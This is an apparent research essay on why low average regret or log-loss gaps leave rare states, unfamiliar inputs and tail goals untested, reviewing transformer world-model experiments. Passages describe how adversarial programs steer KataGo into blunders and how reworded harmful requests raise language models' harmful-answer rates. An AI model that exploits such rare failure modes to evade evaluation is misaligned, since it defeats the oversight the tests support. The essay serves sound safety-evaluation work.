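Low regret doesn't guarantee a small log-loss gap. If an event has probability 0.6 and the predictor assigns it 0.999999, an agent using that prediction will choose the better side of every even-odds bet on the event, but the gap is 4.9 nats. Low average regret across all thresholds doesn't guarantee a small gap either. If the true probability is 0.0001 and the predictor assigns zero, the average regret over evenly spread thresholds is 0.000000005, while the gap is infinite.

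A predictor with a lower log loss also does not always lead to better decisions. Sharma trained simple models on artificial data whose true pattern was too complicated for them to represent. On new data, the models trained on log loss had a lower log loss than those trained on squared error (0.493 against 0.500). Sharma also measured the average regret of decisions based on these models for three different distributions of thresholds. The highest of the three averages was slightly higher for the models trained on log loss (0.0177 against 0.0170).

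Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose plotting each predictor's average loss at every threshold, in a chart called a Murphy diagram, to avoid relying on a single weighting. If one predictor's curve is nowhere higher than another's, that predictor is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, which predictor is better depends on the thresholds that matter to the user.

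### Impossible and unlikely events

Unlike bounded regret, a finite gap in log loss requires a predictor to give every possible event some probability. In the threshold formula, an estimate of zero is wrong at every threshold between zero and p. The regret at each of these thresholds is at most p, but the weight grows so fast near zero that the weighted sum is infinite.

Predictors that rely on observed frequencies easily run into this problem. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) notes that "follow the leader", a method that always makes the prediction that would have done best so far, can have infinite regret under log loss. If a machine has never had a fault, this method predicts a fault with probability zero, so the first fault makes its loss infinite. Sharan and colleagues could not guarantee a finite log-loss gap for predictors that learn from observed frequencies, because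 a rare symbol might not have appeared yet. Han and colleagues avoid this in one of their methods by adding one to every count.

Giving every outcome some probability takes very little knowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes and the predictor mixes its original estimates with a uniform distribution that has a weight of 0.001. Every outcome then has a probability of at least one in a million, and the average loss rises by at most about 0.001 nats. The predictor doesn't need any information about which unlikely outcomes are more likely than others. A neural network whose final layer can output only positive probabilities already gives every outcome some probability.

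An estimate that is far too low but not zero adds very little to the average loss. If an event has a small probability p and the predictor underestimates it by a factor of k, the gap is approximately

p · (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

For the fault that happens once in 10,000 decisions, an estimate of 1 in 100 million is too low by a factor of 10,000, but the gap is only about 0.0008 nats, roughly the same as from estimating 52% for a fair coin. Each further tenfold reduction in the estimate adds only 0.00023 nats.

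The formula also gives the lowest estimate compatible with a given gap if the predictor has to forecast this one event repeatedly.

| Log-loss gap | Lowest possible estimate for an event of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.0001 nats | About 1 in 63,000 |
| 0.00001 nats | About 1 in 16,000 |

An error of this size can matter a great deal for decisions. Suppose a precaution against a fault costs a millionth of the damage the fault would cause. If the true probability of the fault is 1 in 10,000, the precaution is worth a hundred times its cost, but someone who believes the estimate of 1 in 100 million will not take it.

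Evaluators sometimes further weaken the penalty for predicting zero by clipping, or replacing extreme predictions with a fixed minimum or maximum. The simulations in *Every pooling rule has its world* clip every probability to between one in a million and one minus one in a million. A predictor that puts the chance of the fault at zero then has a gap of about 0.00036 nats instead of an infinite one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that clipping limits the average to thresholds inside the chosen range, so the clipped score does not measure decisions with thresholds below one in a million.

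The log-loss gap can also be expressed in money, an idea from John Kelly's 1956 work on betting that Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas develop in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*. In every round, one bettor divides all their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the predicted probabilities Q, and a second bettor does the same with the true probabilities P. When outcome y occurs, the first bettor's wealth is multiplied by Q(y) times the odds on y, and the second's by P(y) times the same odds. The ratio of the second bettor's wealth to the first's therefore changes by a factor of P(y)/Q(y), and the average logarithm of this factor is the log-loss gap.

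If the gap is ε nats per round, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ideal bettor's wealth to the predictor's after T rounds is εT on average. In one of the simulations in *Every pooling rule has its world*, a predictor averaged the probabilities from two independent sources when it should have multiplied their odds. Its gap was 0.089 bits, or 0.062 nats, per round. At that rate, its wealth would be about half the ideal bettor's after 10 rounds and 1/478 of it after 100.

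With rare events, the average can be a poor guide to what happens in any particular series of bets. A bettor who puts the chance of a fault at zero loses everything at the first fault. One who puts it at 1 in 100 million, when it is really 1 in 10,000, will probably seem to do well for a long time. There is a 90% chance that no fault occurs in 1,000 rounds, in which case this bettor ends up about 10% richer than one who used the true probability. But each fault cuts this bettor's wealth by a factor of 10,000 relative to the other's.

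## Why does a good average leave rare states, tail goals and unfamiliar inputs open?

A bound on average regret limits an agent's total loss, but not how that loss is spread across cases. An agent can perform perfectly in almost all cases and fail badly in a few, and the smaller the share of the evaluation those few make up, the worse it can do in them.

### How regret can concentrate

Suppose an agent's average regret is at most ε, and take any set of cases that together have probability p. Regret is never negative, because no agent can beat the benchmark, so the cases in the set contribute at most ε to the average. Their contribution is p times the average regret within the set. Therefore

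average regret within the set ≤ ε/p

An agent can reach this limit by having no regret outside the set and a regret of ε/p in every case inside it, which gives an average regret of exactly ε. If the most an agent can lose in any case is 1, the bound rules nothing out for sets with a probability of ε or less. An average regret of 0.001 therefore allows complete failure in any thousandth of the evaluation.

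A similar bound applies when the cases stay the same but their frequencies change. Let μ(c) be the old probability of case c, ν(c) the new one, and r(c) the agent's regret in it. If no case becomes more than B times as likely, then

Σ ν(c) · r(c) ≤ B · Σ μ(c) · r(c) ≤ Bε

An agent reaches this limit if all its regret falls in cases that become exactly B times as likely.

The first bound is a special case of the second, since looking only at a set with probability p makes each case in it 1/p times as likely as before. The same link appears in finance, where analysts measure risk by averaging over the worst share α of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this average equals the worst average under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before.

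Researchers who train agents on recorded data use a similar factor. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that state and action together. A ratio close to 1 means the data look like an expert's behaviour.

### Rare states

For the controller with the fault sensor, p is 0.0001, so it can miss every fault and still have an average regret of only 0.0001, as the controller that always continues does. That controller also reaches the second limit, because its average regret rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 if the machine ages and faults become 100 times as common.

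Discounting has the same effect on states that come late. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, they work like probabilities, and the steps after the first 1,000 have a total weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. An agent with a regret of at most 0.0001 could therefore act perfectly for 1,000 steps and earn nothing after that.

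In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define the "effective horizon" as the number of steps that contain a given share of the discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps contain 99% of the weight. Yamin and colleagues' threshold for hidden environments likewise shrinks when a state is rare or comes late.

### Tail goals

Nayebi's bound limits a recovered world model's average error over all transitions, so the error on some transitions can still be large. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. With an average regret of 0.04 and γ = 0.25, the regret term is 0.04 ÷ (2/3) = 0.06. Even if the goals are so deep that the other terms vanish, the bound allows a total error of 0.06 × 2,000 = 120, which is enough for 120 transitions to be entirely wrong.

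An agent can have low average regret and still be wrong about where most actions lead. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with 20 possible next states, and each combination always leads to the same one. Then 100 of the 2,000 transitions are certain and the other 1,900 are impossible. Suppose also that an agent bets correctly on all of them except 80 of the certain ones, which it treats as impossible. It loses nearly every bet on those 80, so its average regret is just under 80/2,000, or 0.04. But it predicts the right next state for only 20 of the 100 combinations. Its average regret is low because most of the transitions are impossible ones, which are easy to get right.

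(The number is 80 here and not 120 because these wrong bets have a regret of 1, while the bound with γ = 0.25 allows for wrong bets with a regret of only 2/3.)

Each transition makes up 1/2,000 of this evaluation, so the regret on its goals can be 2,000 times the average. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 on every transition's goals would require an average regret of at most 0.00005.

This evaluation at least tests every transition equally often, but in ordinary use some goals are much rarer than others. If a building's robot has to guide people out of a fire once in 100,000 tasks, an average regret of 0.00001 allows it to fail in every fire.

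### Unfamiliar inputs

Even an average regret of zero guarantees nothing about inputs that never occur in testing. Suppose a sensor sends one of ten codes, and only codes 1 to 9 occur during testing. Two controllers follow the same perfect rule for these nine codes, but at code 10 one shuts the machine down and the other keeps it running. Both have zero average regret in testing, but if code 10 signals a fire, the second controller has a regret of 1 whenever that code appears. Code 10 had zero probability in testing, so no finite B covers a change that makes it occur.

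Even under log loss, a prediction for an input that never occurs adds nothing to the gap, however wrong it is, because the infinite penalty for ruling something out applies only if that thing happens. Nayebi notes a corresponding limit for necessity theorems, which cannot show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

Often only some of the new inputs are unfamiliar. If regret never exceeds 1, unfamiliar inputs make up a share s of the new distribution, and every other input is at most B times as likely as before, then the average regret is at most Bε + s. With ε = 0.001, B = 2 and s = 0.01, the limit is 0.012. The unfamiliar inputs contribute 0.01 of that, and lowering ε would not reduce their contribution.

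### Averages over time

An agent that learns as it goes may make many mistakes early on, so theorists often ask only how it performs in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards. Both use the agent's regret at step t, which is the difference between the best achievable value and the agent's own value, looking ahead from the history so far. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this regret to approach zero:

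regret at step t → 0

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average over all steps so far approach zero:

(1/n) · Σ regret at step t → 0, with t running from 1 to n

In both cases, this must hold in every environment of a stated class.

As Lattimore and Hutter point out, a weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps it spends on them approaches zero. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and an agent presses the wrong one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, so its average regret approaches zero. But its regret under a discount factor of 0.9 is at least 0.1 just before every mistake, however late. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives a similar example, in which total regret grows only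 logarithmically but the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value keeps recurring.

A strongly optimal agent can also keep pressing the wrong button forever, but only at random and with a probability that approaches zero. If that probability is 1/t at step t, the agent makes on average about 14 mistakes in the first million steps and 21 in the first billion. By step one million, the chance of a mistake is one in a million.

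Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, if a computer can also calculate the discount weights. Their proof uses two environments that look the same to the agent. In the first, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" (29 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99). The second is identical, except that once the agent has stopped making such runs, a run of 29 "downs" would unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never encounters the unfamiliar reward and keeps getting ½ when it could get almost twice as much.

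With a constant discount factor, weakly optimal policies exist, but none of them is both deterministic and computable. Weak optimality is impossible for some discount weights that make the agent look further ahead as it gets older.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later constructed a randomized agent that is strongly optimal if its effective horizon stays bounded. It explores more when it expects to learn more, and it decides at every step whether to continue exploring. Thompson sampling, a method that picks a plausible environment at random and acts for a while as if it were real, is not strongly optimal. Once it starts a bad plan, it follows that plan for several more steps, so its regret keeps jumping up.

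### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Both standards measure performance only from the agent's current position onward, so they don't count what it has already lost. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that has got itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

With discounting, such an agent may never have a large regret. Suppose an action irreversibly makes every reward zero, starting 1,000 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the regret from taking it is at most 0.000043. After the action, the benchmark can't avoid the loss either, so the loss adds no further regret.

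Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that is strongly optimal in every environment a computer could simulate is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that no course of action gives nearly maximal rewards forever. Such an agent must keep trying everything, since any course of action might turn out to be better. If it keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually do so. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can avoid destruction only by becoming incapacitated, meaning that it no longer gets such opportunities.

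Measuring total regret against the best policy from the start would reveal the loss, because the regret of an agent caught in a trap grows in proportion to time. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* therefore guarantees slower growth only in environments where agents can recover from their mistakes. Cohen and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor, who does all the exploring, and prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

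### Many uses

A failure that is very unlikely in one use can become almost certain over many. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Failure rate per use | 1,000 uses | 1 million uses | 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

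The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not they are independent. If failures tend to cluster, the chance of having none is higher, but there are more of them when they do occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where each query to a language model has its own failure rate. They note that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A system that fails on average three times in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, but it would fail about 3,000 times over a million uses.

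Repeating the same query can also reveal rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

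### Choosing the test distribution

The strongest objection is that evaluators can make faults more common in tests than they naturally are. If they cause a fault in half of the tests, an average regret of 0.05 proves that the controller catches at least 90% of faults. At the natural fault rate, proving this would require an average regret of 0.00001.

More generally, if the evaluation gives K cases equal weight, an average regret of δ/K guarantees a regret of at most δ in each case. An average over a known, finite list of cases can therefore provide a worst-case bound, though the average has to be very low if the list is long.

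Evaluators can also oversample rare cases and still estimate how often failures would occur naturally. In importance sampling, they draw cases from a distribution ν that favours failures and multiply each result by μ(c)/ν(c) to correct for this. Angell and colleagues did this by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their method requires access to the model's internals, a reliable way to recognize harmful answers, and a ν that gives some probability to every answer the original model might produce.

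In theory, one distribution can cover every possible input. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) applies such a distribution to the running times of algorithms. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs roughly n log n steps on average for n items in random order, but about n² in the worst case, typically when the list is already nearly sorted. The universal distribution gives an input a probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can find the slowest input of a given length by trying them all. This input therefore has at least a fixed share, 1/c, of the probability among inputs of its length, so the average running time under this distribution is at least 1/c of the worst.

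This is the ε/p bound with p = 1/c, and the same argument would work for regret if a program could compute the regret for every input. However, c grows exponentially with the length of the program that finds the worst input. If that program takes 100 bits, c is about 10³⁰, so the average regret would have to be below 10⁻³⁰ to guarantee anything. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, it may also be impossible to sample from such a distribution, in which case it couldn't be used to generate tests.

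Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence has a similar problem. It averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program has 101 bits has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³¹, so even complete failure there barely changes the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments needing 100 bits or fewer determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments need more. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, and Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concludes that the measure is entirely subjective.

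So in practice, an evaluator has to know which cases to include, which can be hard even for a familiar kind of input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹² to the original wording and 0.0015 to one rewording. An evaluator who included only the original would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of 300 million.

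*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a partial solution. One example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so an evaluator who checked each separately could miss the patients whose doses it predicts worst. With the paper's method, the evaluator chooses a minimum group size, such as 5% of patients, and the characteristics that may define a group. The method then estimates the average error in the worst group of at least that size. It can find a group that nobody named in advance, but only among the kinds of patients who appear in the data.

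## Do trained systems show these gaps?

The theorems so far show what an agent could lack while still scoring well. Whether trained systems lack it also depends on how they learn, so we need experiments to find out. Some experiments have found more structure in trained networks than the measure required, and others have found serious gaps in systems with nearly perfect scores.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and outputs probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss.

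### Beliefs about hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. The first hidden Markov model has three hidden states and three letters. The state changes in one step out of ten, and each state produces its own letter 85% of the time. An ideal predictor updates its belief about the hidden state by Bayes' rule after every letter. After one A, the probability of state A is 0.85, and after a second A it is 0.97. If a B follows, the probabilities are 0.54 for state A, 0.42 for state B and 0.04 for state C.

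The researchers recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and looked for a linear formula that turns them into the ideal belief. The formula worked well, even on sequences they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, it fit much worse. The beliefs also became easier to recover as the network's log loss fell during training.

In this process, however, one can calculate the belief from the probabilities of the next letter, so any network that predicts well has to contain it in some form. A second process is a harder test because many different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can have 36 different beliefs. The distances between beliefs in the network's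 activations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. Differences in the next-bit probabilities gave an R² of only 0.31.

Training on log loss strongly favors this structure. A predictor that treats every third bit as a coin flip has a loss about 0.23 nats per bit higher than one that tracks its place in the cycle. But Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem doesn't strictly require a transformer to carry the information forward, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step. The linear form isn't required either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without it.

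The match with the ideal beliefs is not always exact. Bayesian updating works through a sequence one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that parallel processing makes the intermediate representations deviate from the ideal beliefs in a predictable way.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a structure has little effect on the loss. The researchers combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An ideal predictor can't tell which tokens are genuine,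 so it also has to track correlations between the processes. With little noise, these correlations hardly matter for prediction, and the networks left them out throughout training. With more noise, the networks left them out at first but added dimensions later.

So training first produced a simple approximation and improved on it only when the loss was large enough. A small log-loss gap is compatible with this kind of omission.

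### Beliefs inside language models

Language models can form such beliefs about processes first encountered in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The study selected processes that the language models could predict well. Linear formulas recovered the ideal beliefs from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

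In four representative cases, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were only about as accurate as those of a method that uses just the last 4 to 11 letters. By the short-memory theorem, such a short window can be enough for a small gap, so the scores alone would not have shown that the model tracked hidden states. The model's activations contained enough information for better predictions than it made.

To find out whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one. The predictions moved towards what the new belief implied, and a randomly chosen belief didn't have this effect. But a belief includes the probabilities for the next letter, and those alone could have produced the change. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is still unresolved. The R² values should also be interpreted with some caution, because for most of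 the processes they stayed surprisingly high even on sequences with no long-range pattern.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its true hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values slightly shifted the model's activations. The variable kept each value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. A new transformer trained on these documents contained a partial belief about the variable, with an R² of 0.49. The value this belief rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for guessing.

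Jerpelea trained a second transformer on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random. This second transformer's R² on the original documents was 0.41, so most of the first network's success came from recognizing the eight values, and only a little from modeling how they follow one another. Each token carried just 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable, which may explain why the belief was so incomplete.

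The evidence from unaltered language models is even thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features that behave like beliefs. In tests, only one group both helped prediction and altered the model's behaviour when changed.

### Legal turns and unreliable routes

A predictor can nearly always choose a legal next step without any information about the current state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that nobody may use a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

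Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a ride's origin, destination and the compass direction of each turn. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest on slightly altered maps, and a third on random walks. Each model's most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. The first model also found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

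The first model handled detours poorly. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 97% valid routes when half the turns were random and 74% when three quarters were.

Another test compared two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

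They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map, which turned out to be too strong a conclusion for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and from an intersection and a legal move they could recover the next intersection 89% of the time. The model also used this map. When they changed its encoded position to one next to the destination, it usually chose the correct turn from there.

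The model's real problem was that it sometimes lost track of where it was. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This was most likely when the model had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test in which the odd map had appeared.

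By the ε/p bound, an average log-loss gap of 0.001 nats in training would allow a gap of 1 nat in these states. Adding a stronger signal for the correct position raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the model already had a map that could supply much of the missing performance.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already represented Newton's law should learn this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. A program that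 searched for formulas to fit its predictions found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse. A predictor can be perfectly accurate by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, so the measure did not require a law of force. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with such a law.

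*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a network's design can determine which description of an orbit it learns. A transformer given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses, while one given only the most recent positions represented forces, because it had to predict the next position from the current motion.

They also found a more basic problem in the original network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from its representations of these tokens with an R² of only 0.86. A network without an accurate representation of distance can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

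Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so the test was whether they would recognize that it applied. Newer models have since replaced all three.

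The 2025 paper also tested networks on the board game Othello, and almost all of the moves they preferred were legal. Networks trained to output the whole board often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the true one. The networks had kept the distinctions that matter for the next move and lost others.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that a transformer keeps distinctions that don't affect the next token, but the two experiments may have measured different things. In the process with the matching bits, no single layer of the network contained the beliefs, and the researchers recovered them only by combining all the layers. Information spread across layers like this may have little influence on how the network adapts to a new task.

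### Unusual gaps and unusual positions

Transformers occasionally fail even at tasks that need very little memory. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested them on sequences of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read the last bit written. A machine with one bit of memory would never make a mistake on this task. The trained transformers were mostly right but made sporadic errors in a long tail of cases, such as when the distance between writing and reading was unusual. Changing the training method through regularization removed some of these errors but not all.

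Such errors barely change an average score. Suppose a model guesses whenever the distance exceeds a certain length, which happens in one read out of 10,000. It then answers 99.995% of reads correctly, and its log-loss gap is only about 0.00007 nats per read.

Opponents can make a rare failure frequent. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games. They won by steering KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, although they didn't play Go well in general. Human experts learned to do the same without help from a computer, and the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

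KataGo's strength is an average over the games it normally plays, where positions of this kind are rare. Against an opponent who looks for them, they come up nearly every time. Wang and colleagues' result is a real example of a change in the distribution multiplying an average regret that looked negligible.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and changed the design of its network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

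### Prediction error and successful plans

In control tasks, a predictor's average error can also be a poor guide to how well an agent that relies on it will do. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing learned world models. A planner compares possible action sequences by their predicted results and carries out the one that looks best. In one task, Push-T, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position.

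On tasks similar to the training data, plans made with the world model LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time. Maes and colleagues then ran 256 trials in each of four conditions that were progressively less like the training data. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar conditions, but within each condition the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A second world model gave the same result. They suggest that the failures are due more to unfamiliar inputs than to the size of the prediction error.

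The reason may be that an average over a whole run weights every moment equally. A plan can still work despite large errors in predicting where the block will end up, as long as the best action still looks best, but a small error at the moment of contact can make it fail.

In a separate set of tests, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% with the normal appearance to 22% with a block of a different colour and 6% with a different background colour. The physics of the task stayed the same.

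A planner may make prediction errors worse by searching for actions that look good. After learning from recorded data, the method TD-MPC2 succeeded in only 12% of the Push-T trials. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the data, for which its predictions were wrong. If so, low error on the recorded actions was weak evidence that predictions would be accurate for the actions the planner selected.

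### Training, architecture or measure?

A missing structure could result from too little training, a limit of the architecture, or a measure that never required it. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed. Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of taxi models comes close to doing this.

| Training routes | Network | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Test rides without an illegal turn | Success with forced detours |
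|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12 layers, width 768 | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 48 layers, width 1,600 | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 layers, width 1,600 | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 layers, width 384 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, with an added objective | 48 layers, width 384 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The largest difference comes from the kind of route in the training data. The second and third models have the same architecture and objective, but only the third has most of the map. The third also had more data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 1.7 billion, which may explain part of the difference. But the second model had 14 times as much data as the first and was hardly better. More shortest routes don't seem to help much, because a driver on a shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn.

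A larger network isn't automatically more reliable. The two random-walk models without the added objective differ mainly in width, and the narrower one did better on detours. Its map was no more accurate, but it did better because it lost track of its position less often.

The last row adds a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This encourages the network to keep everything that matters for the future, which next-token training alone doesn't guarantee. The share of streets the researchers could recover from the activations rose from 82% to 95%, but success on detours rose by only one percentage point.

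Architecture matters too. In the 2025 study of Othello and orbits, the researchers also trained several types of network on the moves of a walker on a line with five positions. Every network always predicted a legal move. The researchers then tested whether each network, after further training on a new task, gave the same answer for sequences that end in the same position. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, the transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a memory at every step, scored 0.78. Both had the same data, the same objective and a perfect legality score, so how well they represented the position depended on the architecture.

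If the lowest possible log loss is known, as it is for an artificial process, comparing a network's loss with that minimum gives a more direct test. If the network reaches the minimum on its training distribution and still lacks a structure, the measure didn't require that structure. If the loss is above the minimum and still falling, more training may help. If it has stopped falling and a different architecture reaches a lower loss on the same data, the architecture is the likely cause. In the experiment with random tokens, the researchers could also vary how much lacking a structure would raise the loss, and see whether the network acquired it.

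These tests don't distinguish an absent structure from an unused one. To tell the difference, researchers have to intervene on the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they strengthened the position signal. Without this step, the random-walk model would still appear to lack a proper map.

None of the three explanations fully fits the Go programs. KataGo had far more training than it needed to beat every human, a new architecture did not protect it, and training against attackers added the dangerous positions to its data. Most of the new attacks that worked were variations of the original one, so the program had learned to handle the examples it saw without learning what they had in common.

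## Which measure tells us most about safety-critical behaviour?

The best measure depends on what an evaluator wants to learn about the agent. Low average regret may be enough to predict that the agent has a general world model, since the average covers the common situations that make up most of such a model. To assure others that the agent's model includes a rare danger, the evaluator needs a measure on which an agent that ignores the danger can't score well.

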